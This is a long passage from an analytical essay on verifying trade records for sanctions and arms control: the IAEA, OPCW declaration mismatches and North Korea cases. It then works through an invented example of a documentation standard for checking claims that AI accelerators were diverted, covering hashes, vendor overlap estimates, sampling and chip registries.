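The argument over which goods are banned comes partly from the use of commodity codes. In December 2017, the Security Council banned sales to North Korea of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". Those two chapters of the Harmonized System include computers and computer chips as well as factory equipment. A laptop falls under chapter 84, but few people would call it industrial machinery. On a strict reading, every sale under the two chapters is a breach. A more lenient reading depends on what the goods were, which a national total cannot show. The Council's sanctions committee also grants exemptions for humanitarian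 aid, so a recorded sale of water pumps could be correctly coded and still legal.

### The panel's successor

Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel stopped work at the end of April. In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. It published a report on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia in May 2025, and one on North Korean hackers and IT workers that October.

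The new team does not need Russian or Chinese consent to publish, so it is faster and blunter, but its conclusions are easier to dismiss. When the old panel's Russian and Chinese members accepted a finding, other governments knew that experts from countries with opposing interests had examined the evidence. The new team's eleven members are all on friendly terms, so their agreement is less informative. The team also lacks a Security Council mandate, so governments have less reason to answer its questions about suspicious lines in their customs statistics.

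### Reporting nuclear exports

Governments report some of their nuclear-related exports directly to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not using civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. The agency's ordinary agreements focus on nuclear material, such as uranium. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement it adopted in 1997.

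A country that has brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force must report its exports of certain equipment and materials, including reactor vessels, centrifuge parts and heavy water, every three months. For each export, it must list the type of goods, the quantity, the date and the place where the recipient intends to use them, which customs declarations rarely give. If the importing country has also accepted the protocol, the IAEA can ask it to confirm the details and so compare both governments' accounts of the same shipment.

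The list leaves out most dual-use goods, such as machine tools that can make either car parts or centrifuge parts. It also misses exports from countries that have not accepted the protocol. The IAEA needs other sources for both, including open trade data.

Since 2007, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) have studied how to use trade data in this way. Godsey and Lincy describe The Big Table, software that the JRC developed for the IAEA's Trade and Technology Analysis Unit. It helps analysts find the commodity codes that might cover goods useful for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Licensing and customs authorities in EU countries can use it too, but the public can't. A government accused on the basis of a search would therefore have to ask which codes the analyst had chosen and why.

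The JRC also found that many codes cover both controlled and harmless goods, the same problem that affects AI servers. Heavy water, which is used in some nuclear reactors, has its own six-digit code, 2845.10, so an analyst can compare the exports a country reports to the IAEA with its trade statistics almost directly. But nuclear-grade graphite, also used in some reactors, shares code 3801.10 with all other artificial graphite, most of which has nothing to do with reactors. If the statistics show 5,000 tonnes of exports under that code and the country has reported no nuclear-grade graphite to the IAEA, there may be nothing wrong. If the country has reported 40 tonnes and the statistics show none, at least one of the two figures is wrong.

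According to Godsey and Lincy, the Research Group for Biological Arms Control in Munich proposed giving more dual-use biological equipment its own codes in the Harmonized System, so that outsiders could follow the trade without access to export licences.

### Evidence from other governments

The IAEA's members have argued for years about how much the agency should rely on information from third parties, especially intelligence services. Supporters of using it point to Iraq and argue that a government with a secret programme will not report it, so the first sign may have to come from somebody else. Opponents reply that a rival government could supply false evidence, and that an accused government cannot answer a document it is not allowed to see.

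In 2011 the IAEA published an account of possible weapons work in Iran that drew on more than a thousand pages of documents and on information from more than ten countries, some of it about purchases. The agency judged the information credible overall because sources that appeared independent agreed on technical details, people, organisations and dates. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that inspectors would not give it the originals. The agreement between countries would have been weaker evidence if several of them had received the same file from one intelligence service, just as two vendors' copies of the same leaked customs database do not confirm each other.

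Russia raised similar concerns between 2012 and 2014, when the IAEA was extending a system that considers all available information about a country as a whole. Russian diplomats wanted tighter limits on the use of information from other governments. The agency kept its right to use it, but assured members that it would assess the information's credibility first.

The IAEA had already shown that it could reject evidence from a powerful member. In early 2003, the United States gave it copies of letters that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. Inspectors compared the format, contents and signatures with other correspondence from Niger's government, and in March the agency's director general told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic. Inspectors could detect the forgery because a letter contains many details that a forger can get wrong. A row in a customs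 database contains fewer, since it has no letterhead or signature.

During the same inspections, inspectors also examined Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which nobody disputed. American officials believed the tubes were for uranium centrifuges. After examining Iraqi sites and documents, inspectors found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything except rockets. Perfect trade records would have shown that Iraq wanted the tubes, but the inspectors had to visit factories to learn why.

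### Chemicals that both countries declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the closest official equivalent to mirror statistics. Importing and exporting countries must both declare their trade in listed chemicals every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which compares the two figures. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) restates the annual declaration requirement.

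The convention divides the chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons, such as sarin, and closely related substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities for products such as plastics. In 2023, governments declared transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, according to OPCW (2025).

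For Schedules 2 and 3, countries declare yearly totals for each chemical and trading partner. As Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains, the OPCW records a discrepancy when two countries' figures differ by more than a set threshold, including when one country declares nothing. The threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes. If one country declares exports of 100 tonnes and its partner declares imports of 75, the OPCW ignores the difference. If the partner declares 60, the 40-tonne difference counts as a discrepancy.

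Even with this allowance, most of the larger transfers do not match.

| Transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | Declarations for 2019 | Declarations for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers between members | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Transfers above the threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Transfers with a discrepancy | 581 | 567 |
| Share of transfers above the threshold | 71% | 70% |
| Countries involved | 92 | 89 |

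The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center and the 2023 figures from the OPCW. Although governments had agreed on the list of chemicals, the thresholds and the purpose of the comparison, they still disagreed about seven in ten of the larger transfers.

The OPCW had discrepancies for 89 countries in one year, so a discrepancy alone is not enough to accuse a country. Having so many discrepancies also makes real diversion harder to find, because a diverted transfer would appear in the same list as hundreds of clerical differences.

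The OPCW resolves discrepancies mainly by asking governments to check their figures. It says its secretariat follows up with the countries involved and works with others to help them reduce the number of discrepancies. Members also discussed the problem in informal consultations in 2024. According to a WTO guide to export controls, the convention's members have adopted decisions on how to report imports and exports so that their figures are easier to compare. The rate of discrepancies held steady between 2019 and 2023, which suggests that these efforts have not achieved much. Late declarations also slow the work, since the OPCW cannot compare two figures until it has both. Of the 102 countries that submitted declarations of past activities in 2024, 26 missed the deadline.

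Sender and recipient declarations match far more often for Schedule 1 transfers. Governments declared 29 of these transfers for 2023. Both sender and recipient declared 28 of them, and only the recipient declared the other. The rules for these chemicals are much stricter, and both governments must normally notify the OPCW of each transfer at least 30 days in advance, so they are describing one known shipment rather than adding up a year's trade separately. The small number of transfers also helps, because an official can check 29 shipments individually. Even so, a 97 percent match for individual shipments, compared with 30 percent for yearly totals, is a strong argument for recording sensitive goods one shipment at a time.

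Unlike an analyst with a customs database, the OPCW can also visit the places where companies make or use the chemicals. It carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but after 108 visits they recommended that the government add information to its declarations. Errors in declarations also led to three inspections of plants that were not subject to inspection. Mistakes in official declarations are evidently common even when the government filing them is not concealing anything.

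### Sources, replies and confidential evidence

A case from Ukraine shows how the OPCW handles evidence that it did not collect itself. In September 2024, Ukraine reported an incident involving a toxic chemical near the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukraine gave an OPCW team a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. Because Ukraine was a party to the war, the team could not simply trust its account, so it interviewed witnesses and used metadata to check when, where and with what equipment the digital files were made. It also confirmed the chain of custody, the record of who had held the samples at each stage.

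The OPCW then sent material to two laboratories, which worked separately. Both found CS, a type of tear gas that the convention forbids as a weapon of war. The matching results are credible evidence because each laboratory tested the physical material itself. They still depend on the chain of custody, since even honest laboratories would find CS in a sample that somebody had contaminated with it beforehand. The laboratories also could not tell who had used the grenade.

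A customs record's provenance is the equivalent of a chain of custody. Treaty bodies sometimes withhold a source's name from the public, but their staff normally know it and can consider whether the source had a reason to lie.

These systems give an accused government a formal right to reply. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA may not draw a conclusion about an inconsistency until the country concerned has had a chance to explain it. The agency normally gives that chance before asking to visit a site, but it can ask for access first if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government has ten days to answer another member's request to clarify a doubt about its compliance. If the doubt remains, the other member can demand a challenge inspection, although no member requested one in 2024.

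When a treaty sets a deadline for answering formal requests, a member's silence is informative because the member has failed to meet an obligation, whether or not the original allegation is true. A customs service can ignore a newspaper's questions about a leaked record with few consequences.

Treaty and sanctions bodies have confidentiality rules that protect governments and companies but usually still let inspectors see the evidence. One of the eight countries that have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW asked for its name to remain secret, and the OPCW still refers to it only as "a State Party". Inspectors must know which country it is to verify that it has destroyed its weapons. The OPCW published its full report on the Ukrainian samples only because Ukraine asked it to. A vendor's licence can be more restrictive than either arrangement.

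### Purchased records as leads

None of these systems forbids investigators to use commercial trade records. Under the 2006 working group's standard, the experts would still have to verify a purchased customs record. They could ask the exporting country's customs service for the original declaration, or the buyer for an invoice. If either document confirmed the shipment, it would become the main evidence, and the purchased record would have served as a lead.

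Such leads can be very valuable. In 2016, C4ADS and the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, studied companies that traded with North Korea. Godsey and Lincy describe how the two organizations started with the names of ships that the UN and NK News had linked to the country, then used a shipping register to find the owners. The resulting network of 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies led them to Liaoning Hongxiang Group, a Chinese conglomerate run by Ma Xiaohong.

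Panjiva's records showed that one of Ma's companies bought 99.9 percent of its imports from North Korea and sent 78 percent of its exports there. The trade amounted to more than $500 million and included at least two large shipments of aluminium oxide, which can protect uranium centrifuges from corrosion. In September 2016, a month after the date on the study, the US Treasury sanctioned Ma and the Justice Department announced charges against her, three other people and a company.

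The study may have encouraged officials to act, but its shipment records could not have proved the criminal case. Prosecutors accused the defendants of using front companies to make dollar payments for a sanctioned North Korean bank, and customs records do not show who paid whom or through which account. The investigation had probably begun before the study appeared, because a month is a short time to trace such payments. Most of the $500 million of trade may have been legal. That year, Andrea Berger of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, used Panjiva's data to identify nearly 1,000 companies in Liaoning province that traded officially with North Korea.

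Trade records are also weak evidence of what a supplier knew. Researchers at Project Alpha, a group at King's College London, used them with other sources to identify at least 20 trading companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, Dubai and Singapore that supplied Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes. They classified each company as witting or unwitting partly by checking whether the records listed the real Pakistani organisation or a front company. A supplier that named the real organisation probably knew who its customer was, but one that named a front company may have been deceived or may have helped to disguise the buyer.

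In another case, an Indian news agency had reported that Pakistan passed dual-use goods from a Chinese company, Beijing Suntech Technology, to North Korea. Project Alpha found records of several shipments from Beijing Suntech to Galaxy Corporation, a likely front for Pakistan's atomic energy commission. They included humidity chambers, ventilated plastic suits and motors for cooling towers. The researchers could not confirm that any of these goods had gone on to North Korea.

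## A documentation standard worked through on one finding

A purchased record can be more than a lead if its users document it well enough for an opponent to test it. Economics journals, data archives and auditors already have most of the methods needed, so a standard for findings about accelerators can borrow from them.

Suppose a research group reports that Larkmoor Cloud imported 10,000 accelerators between January 2025 and June 2026 but has only 6,000 at its sites. Larkmoor, its records and its figures are invented, but the claim resembles the one about Megaspeed. The import figure comes from 800 customs declarations in Vendor A's database.

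| Step | An error it would catch | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the issuing authority and list the declaration numbers | Another country's records sold as local ones | A real declaration with false contents |
| 2. Save the search, its date and the number of rows | A search that stopped too early | Shipments the vendor never obtained |
| 3. Publish a hash of the extract | A later change to the file | Anything already wrong in the file |
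| 4. Write down the rules for codes, company names and chip counts | A similarly named company counted by mistake | A false description that the rules accept |
| 5. Leave a sealed copy with a neutral custodian | Records the vendor has since revised or deleted | The vendor's own copying errors |
| 6. Get a licence clause that admits verifiers | A total that does not follow from the rows | False rows |
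| 7. Repeat the search with a second vendor | Shipments missing from the first database | Gaps that both vendors inherited from one supplier |
| 8. Check a sample against invoices or waybills | Invented rows and wrong quantities | Forged papers that agree with the declaration |
| 9. Ask the customs authority | Rows with no official original | A false declaration that customs accepted |
| 10. Publish the accused company's reply | Lawful resale, storage or return | A false reply with forged papers behind it |

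### Source, search and counting rules

The source statement would identify the records as import declarations, name the customs agency that received them, and explain that vendor A gets monthly copies from a data broker. It would also list the 800 declaration numbers so that a customs officer could look up the originals. Where publishing the numbers is illegal, the group could keep them in a restricted file.

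Investigators who use evidence from the internet face similar demands. According to the *Berkeley Protocol*, a guide to such work from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), prosecutors must typically establish the authenticity and chain of custody of open source information before a court will admit it. Mehandru and Koenig's definition of chain of custody also includes how long each holder had the material. Larkmoor's declarations passed from the company's customs agent to the customs service, then to the data broker and vendor A. If vendor A refuses to name the broker, the group should record that one holder is unknown.

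The search record would list the three spellings of Larkmoor's name that the group typed, the commodity codes, the date range and the day the group ran the search. The search returned 846 rows, and the group removed 46 duplicates. If a subscriber repeats the search in December and gets 910 rows, vendor A has probably revised its records.

The counting rules matter most where a declaration doesn't state the number of accelerators. Suppose the descriptions account for 7,600 accelerators and the remaining lines have a declared value of $81.12 million. At Megaspeed's average of $33,800 each, that would buy 2,400 more, for a total of 10,000. At $25,000 each it would buy about 3,200, and at $45,000 about 1,800. Across these prices, the total ranges from 9,400 to 10,800 and the gap from 3,400 to 4,800, and a reader who has the rule can try other prices.

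The group should settle its rules before it knows the total, or critics will suspect it of choosing the price that produced the most newsworthy figure. That order is hard to prove. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-assisted genome design for biological risks, marked its acceptance criteria as locked before the results came in. The paper acknowledges that the mark doesn't prove the timing, because it is part of the file it is meant to authenticate. The group could instead send its rules to an outside custodian and run the search only after the custodian has acknowledged receiving them.

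### Hashes and a sealed copy

The group makes the hash by running its extract through a standard formula, commonly SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The group prints the code in its report, and a verifier who sees the extract a year later can run the formula again and compare the codes.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of how reliably language models work as observers, uses hashes this way. It keeps the raw responses from AI companies private but publishes all the derived data and the SHA-256 hash of every restricted file. Readers can rebuild every figure from the public files and can tell whether a restricted file has changed.

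A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not that its contents are accurate. If the original declaration listed 8 accelerators and vendor A's copy lists 80, the hash of that copy will still match.

With one hash for the whole extract, the group would have to show a verifier all 800 rows to prove that one of them was there. Hashing each row separately would let the group reveal a single row, but short rows are easy to guess. If a competitor knew everything in a row except the date and the quantity, there might be 546 possible dates and 1,000 possible quantities. A laptop could try all 546,000 combinations in about a second and find the one that gives the published hash. The group can prevent this by adding a long random number to each row before hashing it, and revealing the number only when it reveals the row.

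The hash is useless if the file disappears, which can happen when a subscription ends and the licence requires deletion. A custodian should therefore hold a sealed copy of the extract, the rules, the code and the search record. CASD, a French centre that hosts confidential data, offers a partial model. Together with cascad, the agency that certifies research, it has checked the results of more than 30 projects. The checks take place in a secure environment separate from the researchers' own, so a forgotten file there cannot make faulty code appear to work.

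Larkmoor would have to see the custodian as neutral, which would rule out an organisation funded by a competitor or a hostile government. The custodian's location matters too, because a local court could order it to hand over the records.

### A licence clause for verifiers

The custodian can admit verifiers only if vendor A's licence allows it. The AEA Data Editor, who checks papers for the American Economic Association's journals, gives authors sample wording for asking a data provider's permission. The sample wording commits the editor to not publishing the data and to deleting them after the check. If the provider requires it, the editor can sign a confidentiality agreement or work on the author's computers by remote access.

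The editor's guidance lists S&P, which owns Panjiva and PIERS, among the commercial providers that have similarly let subscribers share data privately, but it doesn't mention shipment records. Universities including the University of California San Diego, Harvard Business School and Uppsala University have also let the journal's verifiers use computers authorized to access restricted data, according to the AEA Data Editor's *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process* (2023).

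Larkmoor's case needs a different clause. Deleting the data after one successful check is reasonable for a journal, but a disputed accusation may need checking again years later, so the clause should let the custodian keep the extract for, say, ten years.

It should also admit an expert whom Larkmoor chooses. The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires an outside replicator to have had no part in the research, to disclose conflicts of interest and to work at arm's length from the author. Larkmoor's expert could meet the first two conditions and would have good reason to keep a distance from the group. The expert would be biased, but the purpose of the visit is to look for mistakes. A second verifier with no ties to either side could check any mistakes the expert claimed to find.

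Both could read the 800 rows and run the group's code at the custodian's site, but they could not take copies. Suppose Larkmoor's expert notices that 40 of the rows record 500 graphics cards bought by Larkmoor Clothing, a different company in the same business park. The group would then have to cut its total to 9,500.

### Estimating what both vendors missed

The group then repeats the search with vendor B, which holds 600 declarations for Larkmoor. Of these, 480 also appear among vendor A's 800. Vendor A therefore has 80 percent of the shipments that vendor B found. If it also has 80 percent of the shipments vendor B missed, its 800 records are 80 percent of the total, which must be 1,000. The usual formula gives the same answer by multiplying the vendors' counts and dividing by the matches:

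800 × 600 ÷ 480 = 1,000

Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Together the vendors hold 920 different records, so about 80 declarations would be missing from both. If the average declaration covers 12.5 accelerators, as vendor A's do, Larkmoor imported about 12,500 and the gap is 6,500. The group could still keep 10,000 as its main figure, because the extra records only widen the gap.

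Chance alone would seldom move the estimate of 1,000 by more than about 25. A much bigger worry is the assumption that the vendors obtained their records independently.

Suppose Larkmoor filed 1,600 declarations, but a single data broker obtained only 1,000 of them and supplied both vendors. If vendor A kept 800 of the broker's records and vendor B independently kept 600, they would share about 480, and the formula would again give 1,000, which is the size of the broker's file. The 600 declarations that the broker never obtained could not reach either vendor, so they don't affect the overlap. If vendor B had bought its records from vendor A, all 600 would match, and the estimate would fall to 800, as if nothing were missing.

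Other problems make the estimate too high. If the vendors number their records differently and the group recognises only 400 of the 480 matches, it will calculate 1,200. The estimate will also be too high if vendor A mostly collects sea shipments and vendor B mostly air shipments, because they overlap less than independent collections would.

If both vendors name the same broker in their source statements, the group should present 1,000 as a minimum. If neither will name its supplier, the group can look for shared errors, as with the Russian records.

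### Checking 59 records

Neither vendor can show that the declarations are accurate, so the group checks a random sample of them against documents from the seller, the carrier or the warehouse.

If 5 percent of the records were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct ones would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. If all 59 match their papers, the group can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the records are wrong. A sample of 58 would fall just short. If one of the 59 is wrong, the limit rises to almost 8 percent. A group that wants to allow for one error and keep the 5 percent limit should plan from the start to check 93 records.

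Because that result is about records, it doesn't settle an accusation about accelerators. If ten of the 800 declarations each listed 400 accelerators that never existed, those ten would account for the entire gap of 4,000. A random sample of 59 records would still have a 46 percent chance of including none of them.

Auditors deal with this by sampling in proportion to money, so that large invoices are more likely to be picked. The group could likewise number the accelerators from 1 to 10,000, draw 59 numbers at random and check the declaration behind each. If every declaration it checks is right, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 500 accelerators come from wrong declarations. Mistakes of that size could at most reduce the gap from 4,000 to 3,500. The invoices would also give exact quantities for some of the lines where the group had to estimate from value.

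Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a similar check in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Auditors would trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final site, comparing licences, invoices, carriers' tracking data, waybills and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership. They expect it to work only against violators of low to moderate sophistication.

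A dishonest exporter can write an invoice to match its false declaration. Tracking data and warehouse receipts are harder to fake because the carrier and the warehouse produce them, so the exporter would usually need help from someone at another company.

If sellers and carriers supply documents for only 44 of the 59 draws and all 44 match, the 95 percent limit rises to about 6.6 percent. Even that limit is too low if companies withheld some of the other 15 sets of documents because they would not match. The group should report how many requests were refused and, if it can, which companies refused them.

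### Asking customs and the company

The customs service could settle many doubts without releasing new documents. The group would send it a list of declaration numbers, dates and quantities, and ask which match its files.

Governments already have a channel for such questions. Article 12 of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, reproduced in WCO's *customs cooperation*, requires members to exchange information when one has reasonable grounds to doubt a declaration. UNCTAD's *Getting Down to Business* explains that the country asking must first check the declaration itself. APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, notes that the exchange is confidential and reciprocal.

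A research group can't use this channel, but it could persuade a government to do so. The 800 declaration numbers and the sample results might give officials the reasonable grounds they need. Because of the confidentiality rule, the public may never learn the answer, but a government that receives a damaging one can open an investigation.

Larkmoor should get the numbers, the rules and enough time to reply before publication, as sanctions investigators normally allow. It might reply that it sold 2,000 accelerators to a university in Japan, has 1,200 in a warehouse and returned 800 to the manufacturer as faulty, for a total of exactly 4,000.

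The group can check each part. The sale should have produced an export declaration and a Japanese import declaration, and someone can visit the warehouse. The returns look doubtful. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would need about 68 replacements in eighteen months. Larkmoor may have received a bad batch, but then it should have the manufacturer's repair records.

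### Documenting the 6,000 on site

The group's conclusion also depends on the site count, which should be documented as carefully as the import total. The report should state who counted the accelerators, on what dates, at which addresses, and whether the count included hardware owned by Larkmoor's customers. If the count took place in March 2026 and 1,000 accelerators arrived in May, the true gap is 3,000.

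Inspections can also fail because someone stages them. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. If some of Larkmoor's 6,000 were replicas, the gap would be larger than the group reported. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the machines work and to examine the stickers for tampering. Inspectors can also identify a powered-on chip by its cryptographic key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

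Another of their proposals would need very few inspectors. An authority picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Suppose Larkmoor claims to have all 10,000 accelerators when 4,000 are in China. It would have a 60 percent chance of being able to send any one randomly chosen chip, and a 0.6⁶ chance, or less than 5 percent, of being able to send all of six.

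This would require a list of all 10,000 serial numbers. The manufacturer probably has one, so its cooperation could be more useful than a third vendor's database.

### When somebody refuses

Vendor A may refuse the licence clause because its lists of matched company names are valuable and a verifier who finds mistakes could embarrass it. The group can reduce the commercial risk by asking permission for only 800 rows about one company, with prices hidden from everyone except the verifiers. A large newspaper could also make the clause a condition of renewing its subscription, though a small research group would have less bargaining power.

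If vendor A still refuses, the group can publish its search, rules and hash and admit that no outsider has tested the rows. *BioFirewall* assigns each main result one of three levels of reproducibility, and calls a result independently reproducible only if the public release contains everything needed to rebuild it. A newspaper could do the same by telling readers whether a total comes from public tables, from records that verifiers have examined, or from records that only its own staff have seen. Editors would probably dislike printing that last description beside a major accusation, so they would have a reason to negotiate better licences.

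The danger to sources is harder to deal with. If the declarations were leaked, officials could use the declaration numbers to trace the person who copied them. Different buyers may also have received slightly different copies, so even a row count could identify one of them. With leaked records, the group should leave the declaration numbers with the custodian and not send a request to the customs service that lost the records. It could instead ask the exporting country's authorities, using the dates and quantities on the sellers' invoices. The finding would be weaker, but protecting someone from prison is more important.

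Larkmoor's trade secrets deserve some protection too, since it may have done nothing wrong. The public does not need to know what Larkmoor paid each supplier to judge whether 4,000 accelerators are missing.

A government may fail to confirm the declarations because it wants to protect a local company, its law forbids disclosure, or nobody answers the letter. Outsiders often cannot tell which. The group should publish the date of its request and count silence as neither confirmation nor denial.

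American officials may be able to help even if the importing country will not. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export filings and licence applications include quantities and end users, although the filings are not public. These records should now cover more of the region's trade. Under the November 2026 rule on Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries, companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). But the United States is a party to the dispute over chips, so a Chinese expert would have reason to ask for evidence beyond what American officials say.

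### Declaring chip transfers directly

A treaty could avoid much of this work by requiring its parties to declare chip transfers. Several authors have drafted rules that could serve as a starting point.

Grunewald and Fist wrote theirs for US export regulations and based it on an existing requirement for thermal imaging cameras. It would apply to transfers of more than 100 controlled items over any three months that involve a foreign owner or location. The previous owner would have to report the transfers by the end of the following month, listing each item's serial number, new owner and new location. The form would also show whether the owner had declared an item lost.

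Under this rule, officials would have the serial numbers of all 10,000 of Larkmoor's accelerators. They could compare these with the serial numbers on site and identify the 4,000 that were missing. Larkmoor would have either reported where those went or broken the rule. A smuggler could still stay below the threshold by splitting the purchases among 40 shell companies that each passed on 100 accelerators in a quarter.

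International proposals go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity and having producers, sellers and resellers log every transfer in a registry, with random audits added later. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require governments to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, even within their own borders. For international transfers, the sending and receiving countries would both have to coordinate with the treaty's oversight body on the route, custody and receipt. Officials would then track each known shipment individually, as they do with the most dangerous chemicals.

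*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, in which a facility's records must account for every change in its stock. It argues that registration is practical because few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres. A registry that starts at the factory would record Larkmoor's accelerators before any smuggler could relabel them.

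About 70 percent of the larger transfers declared under the chemical weapons treaty do not match, which is a warning against expecting too much from such declarations. In a worked example from OPCW (2022), one country declares exports of 55 tonnes of a chemical and its partner declares imports of 20. Officials cannot tell from the 35-tonne discrepancy which shipments to look for. If the countries had instead listed the serial numbers of 55 exported accelerators and 20 imported ones, officials could identify the 35 missing from the importer's list.

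Serial numbers would not settle every disagreement. According to the WTO guide, the chemical treaty's members lacked a common understanding of "import" and "export" and adopted a decision on the matter only in 2008. Members of a chip treaty would need to decide early whether a server in an airport's free zone has entered the country.

Nothing like this is in force, and current American legislation takes a different approach. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that helps show whether someone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill in November. The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman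 objects that owners could move hardware before a periodic audit. Neither location checks nor audits would by themselves give other governments a record of who had bought which chips.

Direct declarations would also fail if the governments at both ends agreed to hide a transfer, since their false accounts would match. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would therefore have inspectors compare registry entries with factory output, customs and shipping documents, and the records of large computing companies. Purchased declarations could also help them. If Larkmoor's government had declared 6,000 accelerators and the group's records showed 10,000, the inspectors could ask the government about the other 4,000 and expect an answer.
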